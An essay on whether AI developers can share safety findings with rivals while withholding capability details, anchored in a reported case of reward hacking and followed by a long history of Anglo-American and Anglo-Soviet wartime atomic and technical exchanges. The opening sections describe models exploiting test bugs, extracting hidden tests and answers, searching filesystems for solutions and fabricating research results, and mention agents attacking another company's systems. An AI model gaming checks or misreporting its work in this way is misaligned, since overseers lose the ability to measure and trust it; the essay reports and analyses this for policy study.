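# Sharing Safety Findings While Withholding Capability Details Among AI Developers

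## The question and the terms it needs

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, compete to train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models have many faults in common, so what one company learns about a fault could help the others avoid an accident. It could also help them build a better product, which gives the company a reason not to share it. One possible solution is a rule under which developers tell competitors what they need to know to avoid a shared danger, but withhold whatever would help them build a stronger or cheaper model. Whether such a rule can work is an open question, largely because the same finding often bears on both safety and capability.

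### A model that cheats

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model included an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking because training rewards a model for passing the tests, and the model finds a way to pass them without doing the work.

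The cheating also made the measurement unreliable. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR endorsed neither estimate. This is a safety problem for the developer even if no cheating agent ever does damage, because the developer no longer knows exactly how capable its own model is.

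OpenAI had seen the same behavior in internal use. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, OpenAI acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. It suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause, and it describes the absolute rates as low.

Suppose OpenAI now wants to warn a competitor. It could say that the cheating happens, how often it happens, what kind of training causes it, and how to stop it. Roughly speaking, each piece of information is more useful to the competitor than the one before, and reveals more.

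A developer gives up little by disclosing that this happens, and OpenAI has done so publicly. The warning is relevant to competitors because most of them seem to have the same problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, first in the project's change history, then in the files underlying that history, and then across the whole filesystem.

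How often models cheat is more useful to know, because a competitor can compare its own models against that rate. Outsiders can measure some of this themselves. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, compared the coding agents Codex, Claude and Gemini and found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though it included only nine ambiguous problems. Outsiders cannot measure cheating by unreleased models or cheating that happens inside a company, where OpenAI observed it.

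The difficulty starts with the training. Gui argues that models pick up the shortcut during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in environments built from real software projects that happen to leak the answer. Gui infers this from how finished models behave; a developer with its own training records is much better placed to tell whether it is true. But a warning that named the leaky environments would also show a competitor where the developer gets its tasks, how it builds them and perhaps how heavily it trains on them. OpenAI's system card describes the training of GPT-5.6 in a few general sentences that would fit many other models.

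*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives a full published example of the fix. Xiaomi found that its agents would download a newer release of the software they were supposed to repair and copy the repair from it. In response, the company trained the model on corrected versions of the model's own lapses. It also removed build logs, leftover patches and later changes from the training environments and cut off their network access. It then used a dedicated "hack agent" to search for remaining leaks, and repeated the cleaning until the agent found none. During training, a grader set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero.

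Any developer could use that list to make its agents more honest, and also more capable. Xiaomi's report is about scaling up reinforcement learning, and it presents the defence against reward hacking as one of the things that keep large-scale training stable. This makes sense because an agent that cannot fake its reward learns to solve the problem. Xiaomi gave away the method, along with training environments and software. A company that makes its money selling access to a closed model may well hesitate to do the same.

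### Safety findings, capability details and entanglement

A safety finding is a result that helps someone foresee, detect, measure or prevent harm from an AI system. All four things OpenAI might tell its competitor qualify. A capability detail is information that would help a rival build a stronger or cheaper model, such as a training method, a data recipe or an architecture. Both definitions depend on how the information can be used, so the same information can meet both, as Xiaomi's cleaning procedure does.

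Entanglement is the condition in which a developer cannot pass on a safety finding without also passing on a capability detail. It depends on how much the message has to contain. "Check whether your environments still hold the project's later changes" is a useful warning that gives away next to nothing about anybody's training. The whole procedure, with the environments attached, gives away a good deal. (A detailed classification of findings needs more cases than this one.)

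Sometimes nobody can see in advance how a safety finding is entangled with capabilities. The essay *On closed door safety research* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. Researchers intended it to make models behave as people wish, but it also made the chatbot a profitable product, and the profits paid for more capability research. A developer sorting its findings beforehand would probably have classified it as a safety finding.

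The rule under study, called purpose-limited sharing here, is to release only what the recipient can use now for a goal that both sides share. The name is not an established term, but American officials applied a similar rule to atomic information for Britain during the Second World War. A shared immediate goal is an outcome that both sides want and can advance now, as opposed to their later rivalry. In the case of the cheating agents, that goal might be tests whose results developers can trust.

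The words "can use now" limit both who receives a warning and what it includes. A competitor that trains its agents on old versions of public software projects can act today on a warning about leftover changes. The rule gives no reason to send that warning to a competitor that trains in some other way and can't act on it, even though the warning is harmless. The rule also doesn't permit OpenAI to add the size of its training run for context if the competitor can clean its environments without knowing that size.

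### Three practices that resemble it

Organisations with secrets commonly work on a need-to-know basis, under which an employee sees only what the job requires. The test for sharing safety findings between developers looks almost identical, but the recipient is a competitor. An employer decides what the job is, can check what the employee does with the information, and can dismiss anyone who misuses it. Two competing developers have no common employer. The recipient decides for itself what it needs, has an interest in asking for more, and will go on building rival models with whatever it has learned.

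METR's evaluation is an example of publication with redactions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. According to METR, the informal understanding was that they would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, although OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. Anyone can read a published text, so its editors have to consider readers who might misuse it. Purpose-limited sharing tailors the message to one known recipient, so it can contain more or less detail than a publication. For example, a working jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, is unsuitable for publication, but a competitor with similar safeguards can use it the same day to test them.

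Developers who trade information share it only in return for something of similar value. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes a proposed arrangement close to a trade, in which each company would test the other's commercial models for safety problems and neither would keep the data. A developer that trades might exchange a valuable training method for something equally good, but refuse an urgent warning to a company with nothing to offer. Under purpose-limited sharing, it would give the warning and withhold the training method, assuming the shared goal does not require the method. OpenAI cited a shared purpose when it published its lessons after its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to help the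 wider industry with containment and monitoring. It is unclear whether developers would keep sharing if they got nothing back.

### What developers compete on, and who might be told

Frontier developers compete on capability, release speed and price. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes intense commercial pressure to build ever more powerful systems. Part of this pressure comes from the hundreds of billions of dollars that American developers are spending on data centres and other infrastructure. They have mostly kept their models proprietary, betting that paying customers will help cover that spending, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports their fear that cheap imitations will take those customers away. Safety is partly a selling point too. *On closed door safety research*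 argues that a developer may hold back safety work for commercial gain, such as to market its models as more reliable than its rivals'. A commenter on the essay replied that customers pay for everyday reliability but have little reason to pay one supplier to lower a risk of catastrophe that everyone bears. Developers can still sell a fix for agents that cheat, because cheating is an everyday reliability problem as well as a warning sign.

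The value of a capability detail depends on who receives it. A rival can use it in its next model. An industry body can pass findings among its members, as the Frontier Model Forum has done under an agreement its member companies signed in March 2025. It can also act as an intermediary, a trusted third party that collects sensitive data from competitors and returns only agreed results. Evaluators can see far more than rivals because they do not sell competing models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to show METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire materials such as source code, training data and saved versions of its models, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR argues that developers should be able to share technical details with third parties who do not pass them on.

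Governments are also possible recipients. A May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum describes developers informally briefing an agency on early findings, as distinct from filing a formal incident report. The public usually receives the least information. Companies and governments that signed a declaration in late 2026 promised to work towards a public repository of non-sensitive risk information, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports. Purpose-limited sharing could govern any of these exchanges. It is hardest between direct rivals, because the company that most needs the warning is also the one best able to profit from the other details in the message.

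### The argument in six premises

The case for applying the rule to AI developers rests on six claims.

1. **Developers share an immediate goal.** Gui's results suggest that they share a problem, which is a weaker claim. A company whose agents behave well may be content to let a competitor's go on cheating.

2. **Developers can tell the findings that serve this goal from capability details.** Xiaomi's remedy, which is both at once, shows why one might doubt it.

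3. **A finding stripped of those details is still useful.** "Our agents cheat" survives any amount of cutting, and by now it would surprise few developers. The claim has to hold for messages that a recipient can act on.

4. **Developers will keep to the rule under competition.** The sender can call an embarrassing result a capability detail and bury it. The recipient can ask for training data in the name of safety, or use a warning to improve its next product, and the sender may never find out.

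5. **The law allows it.** Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, and Felstead warns that the risk of scrutiny may deter collaboration even where it is demonstrably beneficial.

6. **The rule does better than the alternatives.** Developers could publish everything, share nothing, or report to evaluators and governments and leave their rivals out of it.

The claim that safety findings can be separated from capability details is in tension with the claim that the separated findings are useful. A developer can always make a message safer to send by cutting more from it, but at some point the recipient can no longer use what remains. The comparison with the alternatives is a somewhat separate question, because the rule could satisfy every other condition and still do less good than an evaluator with full access.

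The rule can be tested against the Allies' exchanges of technical information during the Second World War, when the governments were fighting together but expected to be rivals afterwards. Later sections examine the six premises in turn as they apply to companies, which have no shared war to win.

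## Atomic information between the United States and Britain, 1942 to 1948

In December 1942 American officials adopted a rule for atomic information that closely matches purpose-limited sharing. Britain would receive only the information it could use in the war. The British, who had earlier given the Americans their own atomic findings freely, objected for most of a year.

### Open exchange, 1940 to 1942

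Britain began by sharing almost everything. In 1940 it offered the still-neutral United States a full exchange of technical information and sent a group of experts, the Tizard mission, to share its military research. One member, the physicist John Cockcroft, described British work on an atomic bomb. Britain learned little in return because the American programme was behind and moving more slowly.

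The British lead went back to the spring of 1940, when two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Physicists had assumed it would need tons. The British government formed a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate. According to Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, the committee's July 1941 report concluded that a bomb was practical and that Britain could have one by the end of 1943. The government sent the findings to Washington, where the chairman of the American uranium committee locked them in a safe. They had an effect only after another Birmingham physicist, Mark Oliphant, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had responded.

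Roosevelt wrote to Churchill in October 1941 to suggest that the two countries coordinate their atomic work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill took two months to answer, and the British showed no enthusiasm for a joint project. Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British thought they were ahead in the science and failed to see what they could no longer afford. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned him against putting Britain at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

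Within a year the positions had reversed. Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, told Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed on unrestricted sharing the month before but did not write it down, so Britain had no written claim to anything in return for giving the United States a much earlier start on the bomb. According to Kimball, the lack of a written record also allowed the Americans running the project to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend to be.

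### Conant's test

By late 1942 the Americans were moving from research to building plants. The Army had taken over the work, now called the Manhattan Project, and put General Leslie Groves in charge. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior scientific adviser to the government, wanted a clear policy on the British before construction began. On 14 December he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian side of the project.

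Conant argued that allies had only one reason to exchange secret information, "namely, to further the prosecution of the war in which both are engaged" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*). In most fields this justified sharing freely, because both countries were developing and making similar devices. But the British had told the Americans that they would not manufacture bomb material during the war, so Conant concluded that American knowledge of how to manufacture it would not help the British war effort.

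The next day, the committee running the project, chaired by Bush, repeated much of Conant's wording in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). It gave three options. Plan A would end all exchange. Plan B would allow complete exchange, including production methods and free movement of staff. Plan C would let information pass "only to the extent that it can be used now by the recipient". The committee thought plan C best for the United States, at least if atomic matters were considered separately from the rest of the alliance, and worked out what the plan meant for each part of the project.

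| Field | British work | What could pass under plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium-235 | None | Nothing |
| Separation of uranium-235 by diffusion | A process of its own, with a model plant due for testing in spring 1943 | Everything, between the American firms building the plant and the British working on diffusion |
| Plutonium and heavy water | Research by a group moving from England to Canada, with no stated plans for large plants | Scientific research, but no plant designs |
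| Bomb design | Early theoretical work in Birmingham | Nothing from the American bomb laboratory |

(Plutonium is the other material that can fuel a bomb. Reactors produce it, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, helps some reactors sustain a chain reaction.)

Conant's test explains the decisions on the electromagnetic method and plutonium better than the decision on diffusion. Britain had no electromagnetic project and so had no use for American results on that method. On plutonium it had researchers but no factory, so it could use the science but not the blueprints. But Britain did not intend to build a full-scale diffusion plant even if its model worked, so details of the American plant would not have helped it produce any uranium during the war. The committee observed that British results would help the Americans with their own plant, so it seems to have also weighed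 what the United States would get in return.

In bomb design, by contrast, Peierls and his colleagues had helped found the subject and could presumably have used American results at once. The committee ruled out any exchange and gave no reason in its list. One could defend the decision on the grounds that Britain would have no material for a bomb before the war ended, but the same argument would have ruled out exchange on diffusion.

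Much therefore depended on what counted as use, which the Americans decided. The test also assumed the existing division of work. Britain had no use for plant designs partly because it was leaving large-scale production to the United States. Under Conant's test, an ally that gives up work in a field because its partner can do it more efficiently also gives up its claim to information about that field.

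Conant himself warned that it would be hard to share science completely while restricting development, because "the line between research and development is nebulous" and the same people often did both. The entanglement of safety findings with capability details in AI research presents a similar difficulty. Conant wanted somebody to spell out the arrangement carefully. Plan C did that by naming fields, which made it easy to apply to a field that was entirely open or entirely closed. It was less useful for plutonium, where the science was open and the plants were closed, because a chemist who knows how plutonium behaves already knows part of what it takes to extract it on a large scale.

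The committee also assessed what the United States would lose if it stopped sharing altogether. It judged that losing the British diffusion results would hinder the project, but not seriously. The project could manage without the heavy-water group in Canada, which included Hans von Halban, perhaps the leading expert on the subject. Canada might withhold heavy water, which would slow the programme without crippling it, or uranium ore, which worried the committee more. The benefit of ending the exchange was that secrecy would be easier to control, just as American results were becoming military secrets of the first importance.

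The committee also considered fairness and decided that Britain would have no grounds for complaint, because the basic ideas were common to both countries and it was impossible to say which side had borrowed more on diffusion. If either country had a national claim to anything, the committee thought, it was the American claim to plutonium. The report did not mention the MAUD findings or what they had done for the American programme. According to Wellerstein, Conant and Bush also worried that the British wanted atomic information for postwar prestige and commerce, but Conant's letter did not mention this. An official who wanted to hold back a future rival could have made the same recommendations as one who cared only about the war, so the recommendations alone do not show which motive mattered more.

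### The dispute of 1943

Roosevelt approved the restriction before the end of December 1942, even though it might slow the American project. The Americans stopped sending information on heavy-water production, electromagnetic separation, bomb design, the physical and chemical properties of plutonium, and reactions involving fast neutrons, which drive an atomic explosion. This was stricter than plan C, which still allowed the two countries to share scientific research on plutonium. The cuts damaged reactor research at a joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists to the United States, which slowed the work there. The Americans then ended the exchange entirely, which amounted to plan A.

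On 16 February, Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's special assistant, that the American War Department was asking about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). Conant's test could produce this imbalance even if both sides applied it honestly, because under a rule based on present use, information tends to flow towards whoever has the larger programme. The Americans were building plants and could use nearly anything the British found, while the British were not and could use much less of what the Americans found.

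The American reply was slow. The State Department's *List of papers* for the period shows two more messages from Churchill on 27 February and another on 20 March, when Hopkins assured him that an answer would come soon. Bush sent Hopkins an analysis of the dispute on 31 March. By mid-April the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, was also asking about the reply.

Bush defended the policy to Hopkins, probably in the letter of 31 March. Kimball quotes him as explaining that information went to people in both countries "who need it and can use it now" to advance the war, but not to people who wanted it out of general interest or for use after the war. Giving it to the second group, Bush wrote, "would decrease security without advancing the war effort."

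Each side suspected the other of seeking commercial advantage after the war, and both could have been right. Wallace Akers, the director of the British project, came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a large manufacturer, and American officials feared that he and his colleagues wanted to build a profitable post-war industry on American research. Hopkins told the British ambassador that some American officials expected to return to big business after the war and were eager to control the commercial uses of atomic energy. Kimball quotes the historian Robin Edmonds, who thought the Americans saw the British as trying to profit cheaply from an enormous American enterprise, while the British saw the Americans as trying to establish a monopoly.

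Meanwhile, the British studied whether they could build a bomb alone. A diffusion plant would cost up to £50 million, not including research. The whole effort would need about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably not finish in time to affect the war in Europe. The officials responsible agreed unanimously to approach the Americans again first. Churchill took studies of an independent bomb to Washington in May, which gave him a little bargaining power.

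The Americans had also begun to see that they were missing useful British help. By March Bush and Conant had decided it was worth the risk of revealing secrets of weapon design to get help from James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and drafted the MAUD report, and from one or two others. Kellogg, the firm building the American diffusion plant, wanted British comments on it. The test of the previous December did not account for this benefit, because it depended only on what the British could do with the information in their own programme.

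When Bush, Hopkins and Cherwell met in Washington on 25 May 1943, Cherwell explained that Britain's post-war interest was in weapons, not commerce. Kimball adds that Cherwell saw the bomb chiefly as a way to restrain the Soviet Union. Cherwell's explanation may have eased the suspicion about Britain's commercial motives, but it also conceded a point to Bush. Bush had refused to supply information for post-war purposes, and Churchill's own adviser had now told him that Britain had one. According to an editorial note on Bush's record of the *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting* (1943), Roosevelt apparently first learned what they had discussed when Bush told him on 24 June.

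By then Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the exchange would resume, but he did not tell Bush, and the policy did not change. On 20 July he instructed Bush in writing to renew the full exchange. Bush was in London and did not see the instruction for another ten days. On 22 July Bush and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, met Churchill to negotiate terms, unaware that Roosevelt had already agreed to renew the exchange. Bush proposed a five-point plan, and the British drafted an agreement.

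### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. The United States and Britain agreed not to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed that neither would use it against anyone else, or share atomic information with third parties, without the other's consent. Those third parties included the Soviet Union, with which Britain had a separate agreement on technical exchange.

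The agreement set two standards for exchanging information. In scientific research and development, it provided for "full and effective interchange" between people in the two countries "engaged in the same sections of the field". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, exchange would depend on "ad hoc arrangements", made section by section, where these seemed necessary or desirable to finish the project as early as possible. Both standards kept something of Conant's test, because British scientists had a claim to American results only if they were working on the same subject, and information about plants had to serve the immediate goal.

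The agreement differed from plan C mainly in who applied the test. It created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, which had to approve the arrangements for plants and could settle disputes over what the agreement meant. Members and their immediate technical advisers were to exchange information on every section of the project, so a few people on the British side would know roughly what was being withheld from their colleagues, unlike at the beginning of 1943.

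The British also accepted that the American president would set the terms for any industrial or commercial advantages after the war. The Americans had been withholding information partly because they feared what Britain, as a future rival, would do with it. This promise limited its later use, which removed one reason for withholding it. But the promise depended on both governments' willingness to keep it, and it covered commerce but not Britain building a bomb.

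Historians disagree about who won the negotiation. Wellerstein describes Churchill as having persuaded Roosevelt that full cooperation was the only true path. In the American view, the final text did not contradict the policy already in force. The answer seems to depend largely on which clause one reads. Bush feared that Roosevelt had accepted the clauses that went beyond the wartime exchange without full advice. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he recalled that he had worked out the exchange with Anderson and had expressly declined to advise Roosevelt on those further clauses.

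### Groves's practice

Chadwick, Peierls, Oliphant and another British scientist, Francis Simon, landed in North America on the day of the signing, expecting to start talking to their American colleagues. Bush told the British that the new committee had to agree on rules first, and the scientists went home. Negotiations lasted until December 1943, although some British scientists were already working in the United States by the time the rules took effect.

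The clause on large plants suited Groves. According to a passage from *Racing for the Bomb*, which Robert Norris quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's essay, the language about ad hoc arrangements let Groves withhold engineering know-how, and he had his own arrangements ready. Even so, one of his first steps was to share a progress report he had just given to Roosevelt. The British were staggered by the scale of the American effort and realized they would not be equal partners. Norris thinks Groves's dislike of the British went deep, and Brown also calls him Anglophobic. The Combined Policy Committee could have overruled him, but it met only eight times in two years.

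Groves's dealings with the Montreal laboratory show what the clause meant in practice. In 1944 the laboratory wanted to build a heavy-water reactor in Canada. The reactor was unlikely to affect the war, and Conant was unenthusiastic, but Groves agreed to supply the heavy water. He gave the laboratory data from two American research sites but refused it data from the production reactors at Hanford, Washington, where the Americans made their plutonium. He also refused it any information on the chemistry of plutonium or on ways of separating it from other elements.

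The refusal on Hanford fits the agreement fairly well, since Canada was not going to build production reactors during the war. The refusal on chemistry is more doubtful. Plutonium chemistry is science, and people studying a reactor that makes plutonium could claim to be in the same section of the field. But it is also used to extract usable plutonium from a reactor, which is presumably why Groves withheld it. This was the nebulous line Conant had described in 1942, and Groves drew it where it protected more information. The policy committee approved the arrangement.

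### British scientists and Klaus Fuchs

The British had much more access at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, which they would have learned nothing about under plan C. Wellerstein credits the British delegation there with major contributions to making the bomb practical, and concludes that Conant had been wrong to think the British had nothing to contribute. The early restrictions had therefore excluded people who could have helped achieve the goal the restrictions were meant to serve.

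The interruption in the exchange probably didn't delay the American bomb much, though the exact delay is hard to say. In December 1942 Bush's committee had predicted a good chance that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July of that year. On this evidence, the committee's guess that it could do without the British was roughly right about the schedule. The interruption hurt the British more. They lost months of work in Montreal and had to sign away their commercial claims to get back an exchange that Roosevelt had promised them in 1942.

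The British presence at Los Alamos also weakened the secrecy around Hanford. Chadwick visited the plutonium plant once, and the rest of the British were almost completely shut out. Wellerstein notes that they still learned a good deal about plutonium, because people at Los Alamos were designing a bomb with it. Groves could withhold the plant's design, but he could hardly withhold information about plutonium from scientists working on the weapon.

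One member of the delegation was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. He passed on what he learned at Los Alamos about the fission bomb and early ideas for the hydrogen bomb. Brown thinks this largely explains how the Soviets could explode an implosion bomb in 1949. Wellerstein thinks Fuchs's spying proved Conant exactly right about secrecy.

Conant was right in that plan C would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would have done so by excluding every British scientist, including the useful ones. Once the Americans decided they wanted British help, no test of need could have caught Fuchs, because he needed the information for his job. Such a test protects against an ally who asks for more than the common purpose requires, but it does little against an authorised person who passes the information to somebody else. To prevent that, the Allies depended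 on vetting, which failed. Restricting the exchange would not have stopped leaks from the British side either. John Cairncross, a British official, had given the MAUD report to the Soviets before the restrictions began, and another spy, the physicist Alan Nunn May, worked at the Montreal laboratory, to which Groves allowed only limited information.

### Plans for the peace

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), whose title uses the British code name for the project. They rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They agreed that their countries would continue "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both agreed to end it. A few days later Roosevelt told Bush, in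 front of Cherwell, that he very much favoured complete interchange with Britain after the war. Bush wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he was embarrassed to discuss the subject in front of a British representative before he had advised the president in private.

Bush had spent nearly two years defending restrictions on what Britain could learn, but he now wanted to share science much more widely than Roosevelt did. In 1944, he and Conant argued for free scientific interchange in a memorandum to Stimson on post-war control. In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush worried that under Roosevelt's plan the United States and Britain would hold the subject closely between them, presumably to control the peace of the world. The Russians might then make extraordinary efforts to develop it in secret, which could lead to a clash in perhaps 20 years. He thought a secret military race was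 much less likely if all countries exchanged their science completely.

Bush wanted less sharing in 1943 and far more in 1944, but his reasoning was fairly consistent. During the war, the goal was to build a bomb before Germany did, and sharing information with people who couldn't help with that brought risk without benefit. After the war, the goal would be to avoid an arms race, and secrecy itself might cause one. It is impossible to know whether open science would have reassured the Soviet Union, since nobody tried it, and the Soviets were already learning a good deal from their spies.

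After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the American officials responsible for atomic policy had no authenticated text of what he and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

### After Japan's surrender

The wartime exchange lost its basis when Japan surrendered. Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, points out in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the sole object of the Quebec Agreement was to complete the bomb as early as possible for the common safety in that war. The British wanted to make atomic material in their own country, which required the industrial know-how that the Americans had kept from them.

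In November 1945 President Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They soon found they had meant different things by it. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its atomic work at home during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic scientific information, and that he had never understood it to include the design and operation of plants.

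Truman's reading kept the Quebec Agreement's distinction between science and plants but removed its purpose. During the war, the British could argue that a particular plant design would help finish the bomb sooner, but in peacetime they had no agreed goal to appeal to. American officials also had new reasons to refuse. They did not want plutonium reactors in Britain, which would be exposed to attack in another war, and they said that a new agreement might interfere with United Nations negotiations over international control.

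Congress then restricted the sharing of atomic information by law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control originally offered some prospect of international scientific exchange. In February 1946, while Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, to which Nunn May belonged. Brown describes how the bill became stricter, and how its section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Truman signed the McMahon Act that August. Under the Act, passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty, and the term covered civilian as well as military information. The Act bound Roosevelt's successors despite anything he had promised in private. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947.

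The British went ahead without American help, and in January 1947 their government secretly began a weapons programme. Since 1946 the two countries had been dividing new uranium ore equally, and Britain's share was piling up while the American programme ran short. Late in 1947 the United States reopened negotiations, chiefly to get more ore.

The result was the modus vivendi of January 1948, an understanding that replaced the Quebec Agreement, gave the United States most of the available ore, and allowed the countries to exchange information in nine agreed areas, as far as their laws permitted. Arneson admits that the Americans were more restrictive in practice than the British would have liked, and he blames the McMahon Act. The arrangement was closer to a trade of ore for information than to the wartime rule, and once the Americans had their ore, they had little reason to be generous with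 information.

The two sides also had no settled view of the purpose of the modus vivendi. When a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission objected that Britain was making plutonium for weapons, the secretary of defense asked Bush to comment. Bush replied in *British Plutonium Production* that he did not think the British had broken the arrangements. Britain pressed for complete collaboration after the Soviet test of 1949, but Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended any chance of a joint programme.

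Britain exploded its own plutonium bomb in October 1952. It is hard to tell how much American secrecy delayed this, given what British scientists had already learned at Los Alamos. The two countries did not reach a lasting agreement on nuclear weapons until 1958. By then, the Soviet Sputnik launches had left the Americans feeling vulnerable, and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had asked Eisenhower whether the two countries might pool their efforts against the Russians.

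## Technical exchange with the Soviet Union, 1942 to 1945

In September 1942, Britain also agreed to exchange technical information with the Soviet Union, an ally it trusted far less than it trusted the United States. The distrust was mutual. On 20 September, Moscow sent its ambassador in London a telegram about a delivery of Airacobra fighters that Britain had claimed for itself. In the translation by Tank Archives (2020), the sender calls British behaviour "the peak of insolence" and tells the ambassador that he acted like a coward in discussing it.

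### The agreement of September 1942

In August 1942, Churchill had to tell Stalin in Moscow that the Western Allies would not soon open a second front in Europe, and he offered to exchange technical information to soften the news. *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War* (Turchetti, 2020) traces what followed through British and American archives.

The agreement was an exchange of notes, which the British government did not publish. Each country promised to give the other, on request, all information about weapons, devices or processes that it was using against the common enemy or might use in future. If Britain refused a Soviet request, it had to give a reasonable justification. Turchetti calls this the escape clause.

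These terms were much broader than the test of present use that Conant proposed for the British three months later. Under the notes, a country could request details of any weapon meant for use against the enemy, even one it had no means of building. But it had to request them, so it had to know or guess that the weapon existed.

The words about future weapons worried Wilfrid Mann, a British physicist negotiating about atomic energy in Washington. He wanted to know what to say if the Soviets asked about weapons that nobody had built yet. The Allied Supplies Executive, the British committee in charge of the exchange, replied that officials should volunteer nothing but could supply other information on request. In practice the exchange mostly concerned radar.

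The exchange went well at first. By the end of 1942 the committee was planning to send scientists to Moscow as good as those on the Tizard mission to the United States, with Tizard again in charge. Then Cherwell objected to giving the Soviets more, and the Americans complained that nobody had consulted their scientific officials about the agreement. In June 1943 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported difficulty in assembling a team to meet the visitors. Oliver Lyttelton, the minister who chaired the committee, shelved the mission on 23 August.

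### The duty to explain a refusal

Four days earlier, in the Quebec Agreement, Churchill had promised not to share atomic information with third parties without American consent. Lyttelton saw that Britain had now made two promises and might not be able to keep both.

Suppose the Soviets asked whether Britain was working on an atomic bomb. The question was a proper one, because the notes of 1942 covered weapons that Britain might use in future. Britain could not answer without American consent, so it would have to refuse and give the Soviets a reason. The true reason was that it had promised the Americans to keep quiet, but saying so would reveal a secret agreement about atomic bombs. A false reason would break the spirit of the notes, and the Soviets might recognise it as false.

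On the day he shelved the mission, Lyttelton told his committee that "if we refuse it is hard to give a reason to the Russians" that would not embarrass the Americans. The embarrassment would come from revealing that the United States treated its two main allies differently. Turchetti adds that this disclosure could have endangered the atomic collaboration with the Americans and made the Soviets more reluctant to share their own information.

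Lyttelton was preparing for a question that the Soviets had not yet asked. They knew more than he supposed, because their spies had already passed them the MAUD report. They could have asked the question simply to see whether Britain would answer honestly.

A refusal gives away information even without a stated reason. If a government answers ten questions about radar and declines the eleventh, the other side learns which subject matters and roughly where the secret begins. One defence is to refuse some harmless questions too, so that a refusal no longer shows where a secret lies. Britain would have lost part of the exchange it wanted by doing this, and under the notes it would have had to invent a justification for each harmless question it refused. An AI developer that will discuss all but one of its training methods with a competitor faces much the same problem.

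An unrequested warning can also give away a secret. A British file summarised by History Commons discusses whether to tell the Russians that the Germans had broken Russian codes. The warning would have greatly served the common goal, but the Russians would have wondered how the British knew, which could have revealed that the British were reading secret German messages.

### Blackett's draft treaty

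Lyttelton wanted to replace the existing agreements with a single one among all three powers. Patrick Blackett, a physicist whom Turchetti lists as a member of the Tizard mission, drafted a treaty without the escape clause. Any of the three governments could refuse a request without giving a reason.

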